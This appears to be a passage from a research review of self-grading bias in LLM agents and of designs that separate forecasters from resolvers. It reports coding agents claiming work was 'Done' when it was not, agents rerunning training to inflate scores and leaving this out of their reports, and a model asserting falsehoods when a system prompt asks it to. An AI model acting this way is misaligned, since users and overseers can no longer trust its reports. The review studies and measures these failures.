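In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) first tested this with factual questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its own wrong answers as correct, compared with 54% for GPT-5.4-mini and 41% for the larger GPT-5.4. The researchers caution against ranking the models by these figures, because they didn't establish the correct answers in quite the same way for every model.

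They then had other models regrade Haiku's stored answers. Unlike most of the experiments above, this compares a model's grades of its own work with other models' grades of the same work. The table shows how closely each set of grades tracked the truth, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Grader of Haiku's answers | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|
| Haiku's original self-grade | 0.22 |
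| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 |
| A check against retrieved information | 0.76 |

Haiku and models from another developer were about equally good at grading Haiku's answers. Looking up the facts improved grading far more than changing the grader did. But correlations don't measure overall leniency, so Haiku could still have been more generous to its own answers than GPT-5.4 was.

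Asadolahi and colleagues also report that the errors of the stronger GPT graders correlated with Haiku's, at about 0.3, and take this as a sign of shared bias. Part of that correlation arises because they defined each error as the grade minus the truth, so the same truth value enters both errors. If one answer in twenty is right and two graders each approve half of the answers at random, their errors still have a correlation of about 0.16. Some of the overlap between the graders' errors is probably real, but it is smaller than the reported correlation.

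The second experiment tested whether stored scores affect later work. An agent answered 1,534 questions from BIRD, a benchmark that requires writing database queries. For each new question, it saw the four most similar past cases with its own verdicts. It had approved 90% of its correct queries, but also 76% of its wrong ones. As a result, 42% of the cases it trusted were wrong.

Bad examples went together with bad answers. The agent got 32% of questions wrong when none of the cases it saw was a trusted mistake, and 61% when all of them were. Asadolahi and colleagues argue that the errors compound, with trusted mistakes leading to new mistakes that the agent then also trusts. If the agent always had an error rate of 32%, the wrong share of its approved queries would be

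(0.32 × 0.76) / (0.32 × 0.76 + 0.68 × 0.90) = 0.28

When they let the error rate rise with the share of bad examples, their model settles at 45%, close to the observed 42%.

But the 42% can be explained without compounding. An otherwise identical agent with no memory got 47.6% of the questions wrong, and using that error rate in the same formula gives 43%. The 32% comes from questions whose similar past cases were free of trusted mistakes, and those questions may have been easier. The link between bad examples and bad answers held within each of the benchmark's three difficulty levels, but questions within a level can still differ a lot.

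Correcting inflated scores gives better evidence that they do harm. The agent without memory answered 52.4% of the questions correctly, and the agent with self-graded memory answered 54.0%, so even a memory full of mistakes helped slightly. Asadolahi and colleagues then used a program to lower the scores of suspicious cases, such as queries that crashed, returned nothing, or searched for a name that wasn't in the question. The program didn't use the correct answers or another model. About 90% of the cases it flagged were wrong, and accuracy rose to 56.9%. The gain over self-graded memory was 1.9 points in one run and 3.9 in the other.

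A forecasting agent that learned from its own resolutions could have the same problem. If it recorded failed forecasts as successes, it would later treat them as examples to follow.

Stored self-assessments can also be too harsh. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) describes an experiment in which eleven models wrote lessons from a scripted run where the more reliable of two tools had failed by chance. A new session of the same model, which could see the full reliability record, then chose a tool for the next run. It picked the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson and 0.4% of the time after reading an irrelevant note. The effect was much weaker when the record stated that failures were independent, and five of the eleven models showed little or none.

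## What deployed agents report about their own work

Studies that assign tasks to agents can exaggerate how often agents overclaim, because researchers may deliberately choose demanding tasks, as Smyth and colleagues did. Logs of real programming sessions avoid this problem because they record work that somebody wanted done. But a false claim usually comes to light in these logs only if the user noticed it and complained.

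### Claims that agents took back

The November 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, the source of the missing-table case, uses sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of logs from developers who agreed to publish their conversations with coding agents. Most of the agents ran on Claude models. The researchers started with 1,221 complaints about inaccurate reports, labelled in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted or corrected the error.

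An agent's admission that it was wrong is weak evidence on its own, because models often abandon correct answers when someone argues with them. Yang and colleagues therefore compared each claim with the log of what the agent had done. They used later checks only if nothing relevant had changed in the meantime. This produced 395 claims from 297 cases. They could not settle 56 of the claims from the logs, and they sorted the other 339 into four categories, with a few claims in more than one.

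| Category | Claims | Share of 339 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | A form now used drop-down menus, but the page's other controls still took typed text |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | A to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14, when it had 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | One component was causing silent audio, though no test had isolated it |
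| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | A fix was in a set of changes that had been finalised an hour before the fix existed |

In 110 of the claims that overstated success, the agent reported the whole job as finished when an identifiable part was missing. In another 71, the agent promised behaviour under conditions that the program didn't handle. In 56, the agent treated an intermediate result, such as a successful edit, as proof that the whole feature worked.

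The 69.3% is a share of claims already known to be faulty, so it doesn't measure how often agents overstate their success. It is also poor evidence that their mistakes tend to be flattering, because users complain when something they were promised doesn't work but have little reason to challenge an agent that understates what it did.

### The agent that wrote "Done"

One of the 110 cases involved a pull request, a proposal to add changes to a shared program, made from a contributor's own copy of the project. The agent merged the necessary changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to a new branch, a separate line of versions, in the main project, so the pull request had not changed.

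The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts with the main program. The agent uploaded the work again under the pull request's branch name, but that didn't help either. It then discovered that it had been uploading to the main project instead of the contributor's copy. It sent the work to the copy and confirmed that the pull request now contained the work and had no conflicts.

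The tests and the first upload were real, but neither could show whether the pull request had changed. The agent could have settled the question by looking at the pull request, but it did so only after the user objected. Gemini made a similar mistake on the road safety question.

### Missing checks and lenient ones

The agent that wrote "Done" hadn't looked at the evidence that mattered, so we can infer little from its report about whether it would have read that evidence too generously, as a lenient grader does.

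Other cases in the study are harder to classify. One agent ran a tool that finds errors and formatting problems in code, but filtered the output to show only lines containing "Checked". It saw only that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. The agent did run a check, but its filter could hide messages about any problems the tool found.

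In another case, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a stand-in for the program that normally loads it. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung as soon as the user tried it. This is closer to lenient grading, because the agent had a relevant result and concluded too much from it. The same model might have drawn the same conclusion from another agent's test, so the leniency may not be specific to its own work.

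False reports of any kind take up users' time. After a user challenged one, dealing with the problem typically took three more user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent activity. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because some cases took much longer. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in a random sample from other sessions, although the broken software was probably part of the reason.

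### False claims that nobody challenged

Yang and colleagues drew a separate sample of 435 reports without regard to complaints, so it includes honest reports and false claims that users missed. In this sample, 37% of reports contained a false or unsupported claim. No problem was identified in 273 reports, while 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

Individual claims were more reliable than whole reports. The study's published results for an automated detector imply that 484 of the 2,356 claims with a clear verdict, or about 21%, were false or unsupported. A report that makes several claims is more likely to contain at least one of these.

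Users seem to let many of these errors pass. Tang and colleagues had 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat. If the 1,221 complaints include all those they found in these sessions, at most 21% of the sessions contained a complaint about an inaccurate report. Yet when annotators checked one sampled report per session, 37% of the reports contained a false or unsupported claim. The annotators were looking for problems, so some of the difference may come from errors too small for a user to mention while trying to get work done.

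The detector, FaithDetector, uses a separate model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to compare a report with the log that preceded it, following detailed instructions based on the four categories. The published scores imply that it flagged 421 of the 484 faulty claims and raised 42 false alarms. When Yang and colleagues asked the same model to find unfaithful claims without those instructions, it flagged 289 and raised 78 false alarms. It missed, for example, a claim that a list had "infinite scroll", when the code loaded more items only if the user clicked a button.

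Most SWE-chat sessions used Claude, so the model checking a report usually came from a different developer than the model that wrote it. The results don't show that Claude would have been more lenient. Researchers could test that by having Claude and GPT-6 Astra check the same reports with the same instructions, provided the set included enough reports by both models.

### Complaints in 20,574 coding sessions

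Tang and colleagues studied a larger collection, which combined the SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 others that developers had exported with a tool called SpecStory and placed in public code repositories. GPT-5.4 searched the logs for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass by the same model discarded nearly half of the episodes because the logs didn't support them, which left 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

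Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.6% of the 16,118 episodes. Only breaches of the developer's explicit instructions (38.3%) and misreadings of what the developer wanted (27.0%) were more common. An episode could have more than one label.

The 22.6% corresponds to about 3,640 episodes, not to a share of the 20,574 sessions, and one session can contain several episodes. At most 17.7% of sessions had a recorded complaint of this kind, which would be the share if every episode came from a different session. The share with an inaccurate report could be higher, because the count leaves out errors that nobody objected to.

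Tang and colleagues' definition of an episode also leaves out many honest corrections. A mistake that an agent notices and corrects before the developer objects may never enter the data, which may be partly why agents fixed the problem without prompting in only 3% of the episodes with a visible resolution.

Inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of episodes per user message fell. Agents' reports could therefore still have become more reliable. For example, if all episodes had fallen from 100 to 50 per 1,000 messages while the share involving inaccurate self-reporting rose from 20% to 24%, those episodes would have fallen from 20 to 12 per 1,000 messages.

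The share of self-reporting problems may also have grown partly because command-line sessions became more common later in the period. These problems made up 26.7% of episodes in command-line sessions and 20.4% in code-editor sessions. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two settings separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant.

Both collections contain only sessions that developers chose to make public, which probably overrepresents enthusiasts and leaves out private company work. SWE-chat may also be missing sessions whose results the developer abandoned, because its logs were saved along with the code. If agents fail more often in those sessions, the logs would make agents' reports look more reliable than they are.

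### What developers disclose in system cards

AI companies can examine sessions that outside researchers never see, and they publish some of what they find in system cards, the documents on a model's abilities and risks that are released with it. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. They also quote Anthropic's statement in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

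Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers 886 real sessions of internal work with Mythos 5, according to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), an analysis of the card. Anthropic identified six recurring patterns of failure in these sessions, including skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. These failures resemble the "Done" case more than lenient grading, and they suggest that the problem persists in much stronger models. Comparing them with the 37% found in SWE-chat would require the number of Mythos 5 reports that contained a false claim.

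Digital Applied (2026), another analysis of the same card, gives Fable 5 a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of coding work, down from 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. This large improvement may not carry over to other kinds of work, since Fable 5 was often misleading about the files it had skipped in OverclaimBench.

Honesty can also get worse in one respect while improving in another. In the card for the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often complies when a deployer uses the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to ask it to assert something it knows to be false. This is a different fault from overclaiming without being asked to, and a single honesty score could hide the difference.

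System cards are also a form of self-grading, because the company chooses the tests and decides which results to publish. The disclosures above are credible evidence that the problem exists because they are unflattering to the companies that published them, but they are weaker evidence for comparing one company's models with another's.

### When models compare their work with people's

None of these sources shows whether a model would have judged somebody else's work more strictly. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) comes closer. For that study, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people.

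This looks more like self-preference than a false "Done" does, because the models chose their own work over an alternative that human graders had judged better. But a model that favored any AI-written work, or couldn't distinguish good research from polished research, would make the same choice. Replacing the model's own attempt with another model's equally flawed one, as Roytburg and colleagues did with wrong answers, would show whether the model specifically favored its own work.

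An earlier round of the same project shows how a model can misjudge its work without any such preference. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, apparently because it didn't recognise its own mistake rather than because it was lenient about it.

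In another Epoch experiment, the agents did recognise the problem. Owen and Bye (2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*) gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each of computing on specialised chips and asked them to invent a better way to train a model. The task was set for them, but it resembled a real research project. When the agents struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky one would look like an improvement.

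The transcripts show that both agents knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Either way, the reports were more favourable than the agents' own reasoning, so a misleading report doesn't always mean the agent graded its work leniently.

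## Designs that separate the predictor from the resolver

The most direct way to keep a model from grading its own work generously is to have a resolver with fewer ties to that work grade it. The table lists seven designs, from least to most separation between predictor and resolver.

| Resolver | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The same model in a fresh context | The pull of its own earlier turn | Labels, familiar wording, blind spots |
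| The same model, with author and forecast hidden | Labels, and the pull of a visible forecast | Blind spots, and familiar wording if it reads the predictor's reasoning |
| Another model from the same family | Mistakes peculiar to the predictor | Family preference, blind spots from shared training |
| A model from another family | Most family preference | Mistakes common to most models, general leniency |
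| A panel of different families | The quirks of any one judge | Mistakes that most of the panel shares |
| A fixed data source | Judgment about what counts as evidence | A badly chosen, late or manipulated source |
| A human | Blind spots peculiar to models | Personal stakes, leniency, slowness |

The first two designs, using a fresh context and hiding names, require almost no extra resources. A fresh context clearly helped in the code-rating experiment, but hiding names did little in the medical study. Neither design helps when a model resolves a forecast using the same wrong assumption it used to make the forecast.

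More separation doesn't guarantee better verdicts. A weak model from an unrelated family may be independent of the predictor and still wrong more often.

### Changing the question instead of the judge

If only one model is available, different instructions may reduce its bias. Yang and colleagues, who had measured self-preference on answers of about equal quality, tested one such set of instructions in April 2026. The judge compares two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, picking a winner on each, and the answer that wins at least three of the five comparisons wins overall. A familiar style might sway the judge's general impression, but it should have less influence when the judge is asked directly which answer is more accurate.

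They tried this on four models that had favoured themselves, and self-preference fell by an average of 31.5%. Most of the reduction came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9%. If 31.5% is the plain average of the four reductions, the other three models' self-preference fell by only about 19% on average. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before voting sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

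It isn't clear which part of the method helped, because the paper describes the original procedure once as a one-letter choice between two answers and once as separate marks out of ten on the same five qualities. If the second description is right, the judges were already considering the qualities separately, and the gain came from comparing the answers directly.

The bias measure also counts a vote only if the judge picks the same answer whichever order the two are shown in. A method that made judges less consistent would therefore lower the measured bias without making them fairer. Yang and colleagues partly address this by reporting that the judges could still identify clearly better answers.

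The nearest equivalent for a forecast would be to split the criteria into separate questions, such as whether the count reached 2,000, whether it came from the CDC and whether it covered the right dates. Nobody seems to have tested this on forecasts. The rubric experiments suggest it would help only partly, since judges favoured their own programs even when they checked one criterion at a time.

### Three models on 1,189 Kalshi questions

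Kota's May 2026 thesis is the fullest test of a panel of resolvers. For each question, a search service returned up to ten sources, none published more than a day after the resolution date. The same sources went to three models: DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model identified as GPT-5 Nano in the text but GPT-4o in the tables. Each model answered yes or no, stated its confidence and gave its reasons.

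Kota compared two ways of combining the answers. In one, the models voted independently, with or without extra weight for confident votes. In the other, each model read the other two models' anonymous answers and reasoning and could revise its answer before the final vote.

| Resolver | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama alone | 81.2% |
| OpenAI model alone | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek alone | 82.4% |
| Majority vote | 82.9% |
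| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
| Vote after discussion | 76.1% |

The best panel got about 12 more questions right than DeepSeek did alone. Kota calls this gain significant, but the published tests compare the voting methods only with one another.

The three models tended to fail on the same questions, with error correlations between 0.53 and 0.69. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time.

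One question asked whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion. All three models worked this out but answered no because no source explicitly confirmed that the bill had become law. The correct answer was yes. A panel can't fix this kind of error because all its members agree on the wrong answer.

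Kota blames the poor result after discussion on confidently wrong models talking the others out of correct answers. The thesis's numbers don't support this as the main cause. Models changed their answers only 88 times, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. A net loss of two correct answers can't explain a drop of seven percentage points. The models' answers must already have been worse before they read each other's reasoning, perhaps because the discussion version used different prompts. Discussion didn't help, but this experiment is only weak evidence that it does much harm.

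### When the panel should ask a person

Disagreement within the panel was a useful sign that its answer might be wrong. When the models voted independently, the majority answer was right on 88.3% of the 978 questions where all three agreed, but on only 57.8% of the 211 where they split.

Sending people only the questions with split votes would still leave many errors. Judging from the figures, the majority vote was wrong on about 203 questions, and the vote was unanimous on about 114 of those.

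Kota therefore proposes a stricter rule: the panel settles a question only if all three models agree and their average confidence is high. The rule settled 563 questions with 97.9% accuracy, or about 12 errors. People would have to resolve the other 626, which would take about 136 hours at the FutureSearch expert's pace of 13 minutes per question. Kota tested the rule on the same questions used to devise it, so it may do worse on new ones.

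The models could not answer that the evidence was insufficient. In one case, all three had only old forecasts of the S&P 500 share index and wrongly answered no when asked whether it had passed a certain level. Kota suggests letting the models abstain, which could send some of these unanimous mistakes to a person.

The thesis doesn't test self-leniency, but it shows how much power one biased panel member could have. On a panel of three, each member decides the result whenever the other two disagree. In Kota's data, two models disagreed on about 12% of questions on average. A predictor on such a panel could therefore settle about one question in eight in its own favour, so excluding the predictor would be safer.

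### Why copies of one model add little

Kota's panel had three different models. Copies of one model share even more of their mistakes than different models do. In the FutureSearch study, the two Gemini agents with identical prompts disagreed on fewer than 5% of questions.

Suppose a model always gets the same 8% of questions wrong, and gets each question in another 8% wrong one time in four. A single copy is wrong on 8 + 2 = 10% of questions. A majority vote of three copies is wrong on 9.25%, and adding more copies cannot bring the error rate below 8%.

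Voting can also strengthen a bias, even as it makes verdicts more consistent. Suppose that, when the evidence is unclear, a model sides with its own earlier forecast 60% of the time. If the runs are otherwise independent, a majority of three copies will favor that forecast 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 copies about 98% of the time.

### Fixing the data source

For some questions, a program can read the answer from a source named in advance. Kota gives the example of Bitcoin's price on a particular day, which a price service can supply directly. A web search may return commentary or the price on a different day. The best panel in the thesis was right on only 66% of cryptocurrency questions, many of which would probably have been easy to resolve with the right data feed.

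Researchers can also choose questions that an outside body will resolve. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests groups of agents on prediction markets for this reason, and describes the outcomes as "independent of any judge, curator, or evaluator". The outcomes are independent of the experimenters and their models, but a judge may still have been involved, since traders with money on a Polymarket question can vote on its outcome.

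A fixed source can also give the wrong answer. In 2025, one prediction market depended on when the US Office of Personnel Management's website showed that a government shutdown had ended. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the website didn't change until the next day, so traders who had correctly predicted the 12th lost their bets. A fixed source still removes self-leniency, because its mistakes don't depend on who made the prediction.

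### Fixing the model and the prompt

The shutdown case comes from a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*. In it, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, proposes a way to resolve questions that can't be settled with a data feed. The creator of a contract would name the exact version of a language model, its full prompt and the sources it may use. A blockchain would store these choices so nobody could change them later. Traders could inspect them before betting, and the named model would resolve the contract after the deadline.

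a16z crypto has an interest in the idea, because it belongs to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in Kalshi. Hall works with its research lab and advises blockchain projects.

The proposal would stop a platform from choosing a convenient judge once it knew the outcome. In research, the same rule would stop a developer from trying several resolvers and publishing the most flattering score. Unlike many UMA voters, the model also wouldn't own shares in the outcome. But it could still grade itself leniently if it had made one of the forecasts, so the contract should name a model that made none of them.

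Hall concedes that people could manipulate the sources. A market on territorial control in Ukraine relied on a particular online map, and someone allegedly edited the map to change the result. With a language model as judge, an attacker might plant a false story in a news outlet that the model consults. Hall expects this to be expensive with major outlets and recommends using several sources. But publishing the model and prompt lets anyone test drafts of a false story until one changes the verdict.

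A locked model's mistakes would also be hard to correct. Hall responds that traders can allow for a model's known weaknesses, so it needs to be predictable rather than perfect. This might be acceptable for a market, but it is a poor basis for grading forecasts, because someone who correctly predicted an event could score worse than someone who predicted the model's mistake. Hall leaves cases where a model is obviously wrong to later governance.

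Allen and colleagues describe three ways to deal with such errors. A platform can use models only where a mistake would do little harm, let people challenge the verdict, or have people decide when the model abstains. The last two reintroduce human discretion, although the contract could specify the people and the grounds for an appeal in advance.

Developers retire old models, so a contract that runs for years might also outlast the model chosen to judge it. Naming a model whose weights anyone can download would avoid this.

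### Outcomes that nobody can check

Some forecasts can never be reliably resolved. For example, we can't observe how many people would have died without a particular health policy. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes scoring such forecasts against a later forecast by someone with more information.

Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and give their own probability. After each forecast, the market ends with a small fixed probability. The last few traders get a flat fee, and everyone else receives

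payment = r ln(q / q′) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − q′))

Here q is the trader's forecast, q′ is the forecast just before it, and r is the final one. Suppose a trader moves the market from 50% to 70%. If the final forecast is 80%, the payment is 0.8 × ln(1.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.6), or about 0.17. If the final forecast is 40%, the trader loses about 0.17.

Traders do best by reporting the number they expect the final forecast to be, which isn't automatically what they believe. A trader might exaggerate to mislead the final forecaster. If that forecaster couldn't see the earlier reports, a trader might instead stay close to what everyone believed at the start. Both temptations fade if the final forecaster has enough information that the trader lacks. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then the best strategy, provided everyone else is honest and five conditions hold:

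- Traders are rational and indifferent to risk, and they all know this about one another.
- They start with the same beliefs about the outcome and about what kinds of information others may have.
- Different private information leads to different forecasts, so later traders can work out what earlier ones knew.
- Once the outcome is given, one trader's information reveals nothing further about another's.
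- Each trader's information is worth something, but nobody's is close to conclusive.

The number of traders needed between a forecast and the final one depends on how good their information is. If each trader has a private clue that points to the right answer 90% of the time, then by the paper's formula, 11 later traders are enough to make the final forecast a trader expects differ from their own belief by less than one percentage point. If the clues are right 75% of the time, it takes 30 traders, and at 60% it takes 149.

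Language models would have trouble meeting these conditions. Copies of one model may share a prior, but they add little new information. Different models add more, but they start from different priors, and Kota found that their errors overlap. If all the models make the same error in interpreting a policy, the final forecast will confirm it.

The design has other stable outcomes besides honesty. Everyone could repeat the same number, though they would then earn nothing, or swap yes and no. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) adds that the final trader is "extremely powerful" and that the design would be tricky to run as a market open to anyone. For example, one person with several accounts might control both an early forecast and the final one.

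*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment on peer prediction, a scheme related to self-resolving markets that pays people according to how their reports compare with other people's. Players quickly learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, and they were less truthful than people paid a fixed fee. The experiment shows that people may not choose honesty even when it is proven to be one stable strategy. It doesn't show that a self-resolving market would fail, because the game was very simple and made false agreement profitable.

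Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models. A small "expert" model estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without and then with another model's answer in view. The second model's score is the increase in log-probability:

score = log P(first answer | second answer) − log P(first answer)

Answers can be scored by how much they help predict other models' answers, since honest, informative answers should help more. An 8-billion-parameter model that had been trained to deceive recovered most of its lost accuracy when it was retrained on these scores, although the expert model used in the scoring had only 135 million parameters. Ordinary LLM judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judges' size.

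Collusion remains mostly unsolved in the theory. Even without colluding, two models that share a blind spot could both be rewarded for wrong answers, because one model's wrong answer helps predict the other's. Self-resolving markets and peer prediction are therefore worth trying mainly where no outcome will ever be available. A forecast about measles cases, by contrast, should wait for the CDC's data.

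### A crossed audit

For forecasts with checkable outcomes, the following procedure would limit self-leniency and also measure it:

1. Before the outcome is known, store both models' forecasts and the full resolution criteria where nobody can change them.
2. Write the void rules at the same time, including what to do if the named source is missing.
3. After the deadline, give each model the same evidence in a fresh context, without either forecast.
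4. Have both models resolve every question, so that each one grades its own forecasts and the other's.
5. Have a person check every question on which the verdicts differ, without knowing which model gave which verdict.

Giving the models the same evidence means that differences in their verdicts come from how they interpret it. Letting each model search for its own evidence would also expose bias in what it looks for, but would add more random disagreement.

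When two models resolve the same questions differently, the direction of their disagreements shows whether they favour themselves. Suppose model A forecast 80% and model B forecast 20%. If A resolves the question yes and B resolves it no, each verdict favours the resolver's own forecast. If the verdicts are reversed, each favours the other model's forecast. Researchers can count both kinds of disagreement without knowing the true answer. If one model voids a question, the void can count as the opposite of the other model's verdict, because it removes the benefit that verdict would have given.

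To cancel out any general tendency to say yes, each model should have the higher forecast on half of the questions. Suppose instead that model A had the higher forecast on 80% of them and said yes in 80% of the cases where the two models' resolutions differed. Even with no self-leniency, about 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of those differences would appear to favour the forecaster.

With balanced questions, that share should be about 50% if neither model favours itself. Suppose it is really 75%. The number of differences needed for an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, is about

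((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.75 × 0.25)) / (0.75 − 0.5))² ≈ 29

If verdicts differ on 5% of questions, it takes 580 questions to get 29 differences. The formula is approximate, and with 29 differences an exact test has only about a 71% chance of detecting the bias. With 30 differences, or 600 questions, the chance reaches 80%.

A bias of this size would be worth finding. If the two models' forecasts typically differed by 20 percentage points, replacing one model's verdicts with the other's would change the gap between their Brier scores by 0.05 × (0.75 − 0.25) × 0.4 = 0.010, about two-thirds of Gemini's lead over GPT-5 in the FutureSearch study.

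Resolving all 580 questions by hand would take about 126 hours at 13 minutes each. Checking only the 29 on which the models disagree would take about six hours. But the person should also check a random sample of the questions on which the models agree, since 12% of the unanimous verdicts in Kota's test were wrong. A sample of 100 would add about 22 hours.

The required number of questions depends heavily on the assumed rates at which verdicts differ and at which those differences favour the forecaster. If verdicts differed on 12% of questions, as they did between pairs of Kota's models, about 250 questions would provide 30 differences. But if only 60% of the differences favoured the forecaster, the audit would need about 194 differences, or nearly 3,900 questions at the original 5% rate.

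The audit should also use only one question from each market, because a model that misjudges one event may get several related questions wrong. Kota's 1,189 questions came from 703 markets, since some covered different outcomes of the same event.
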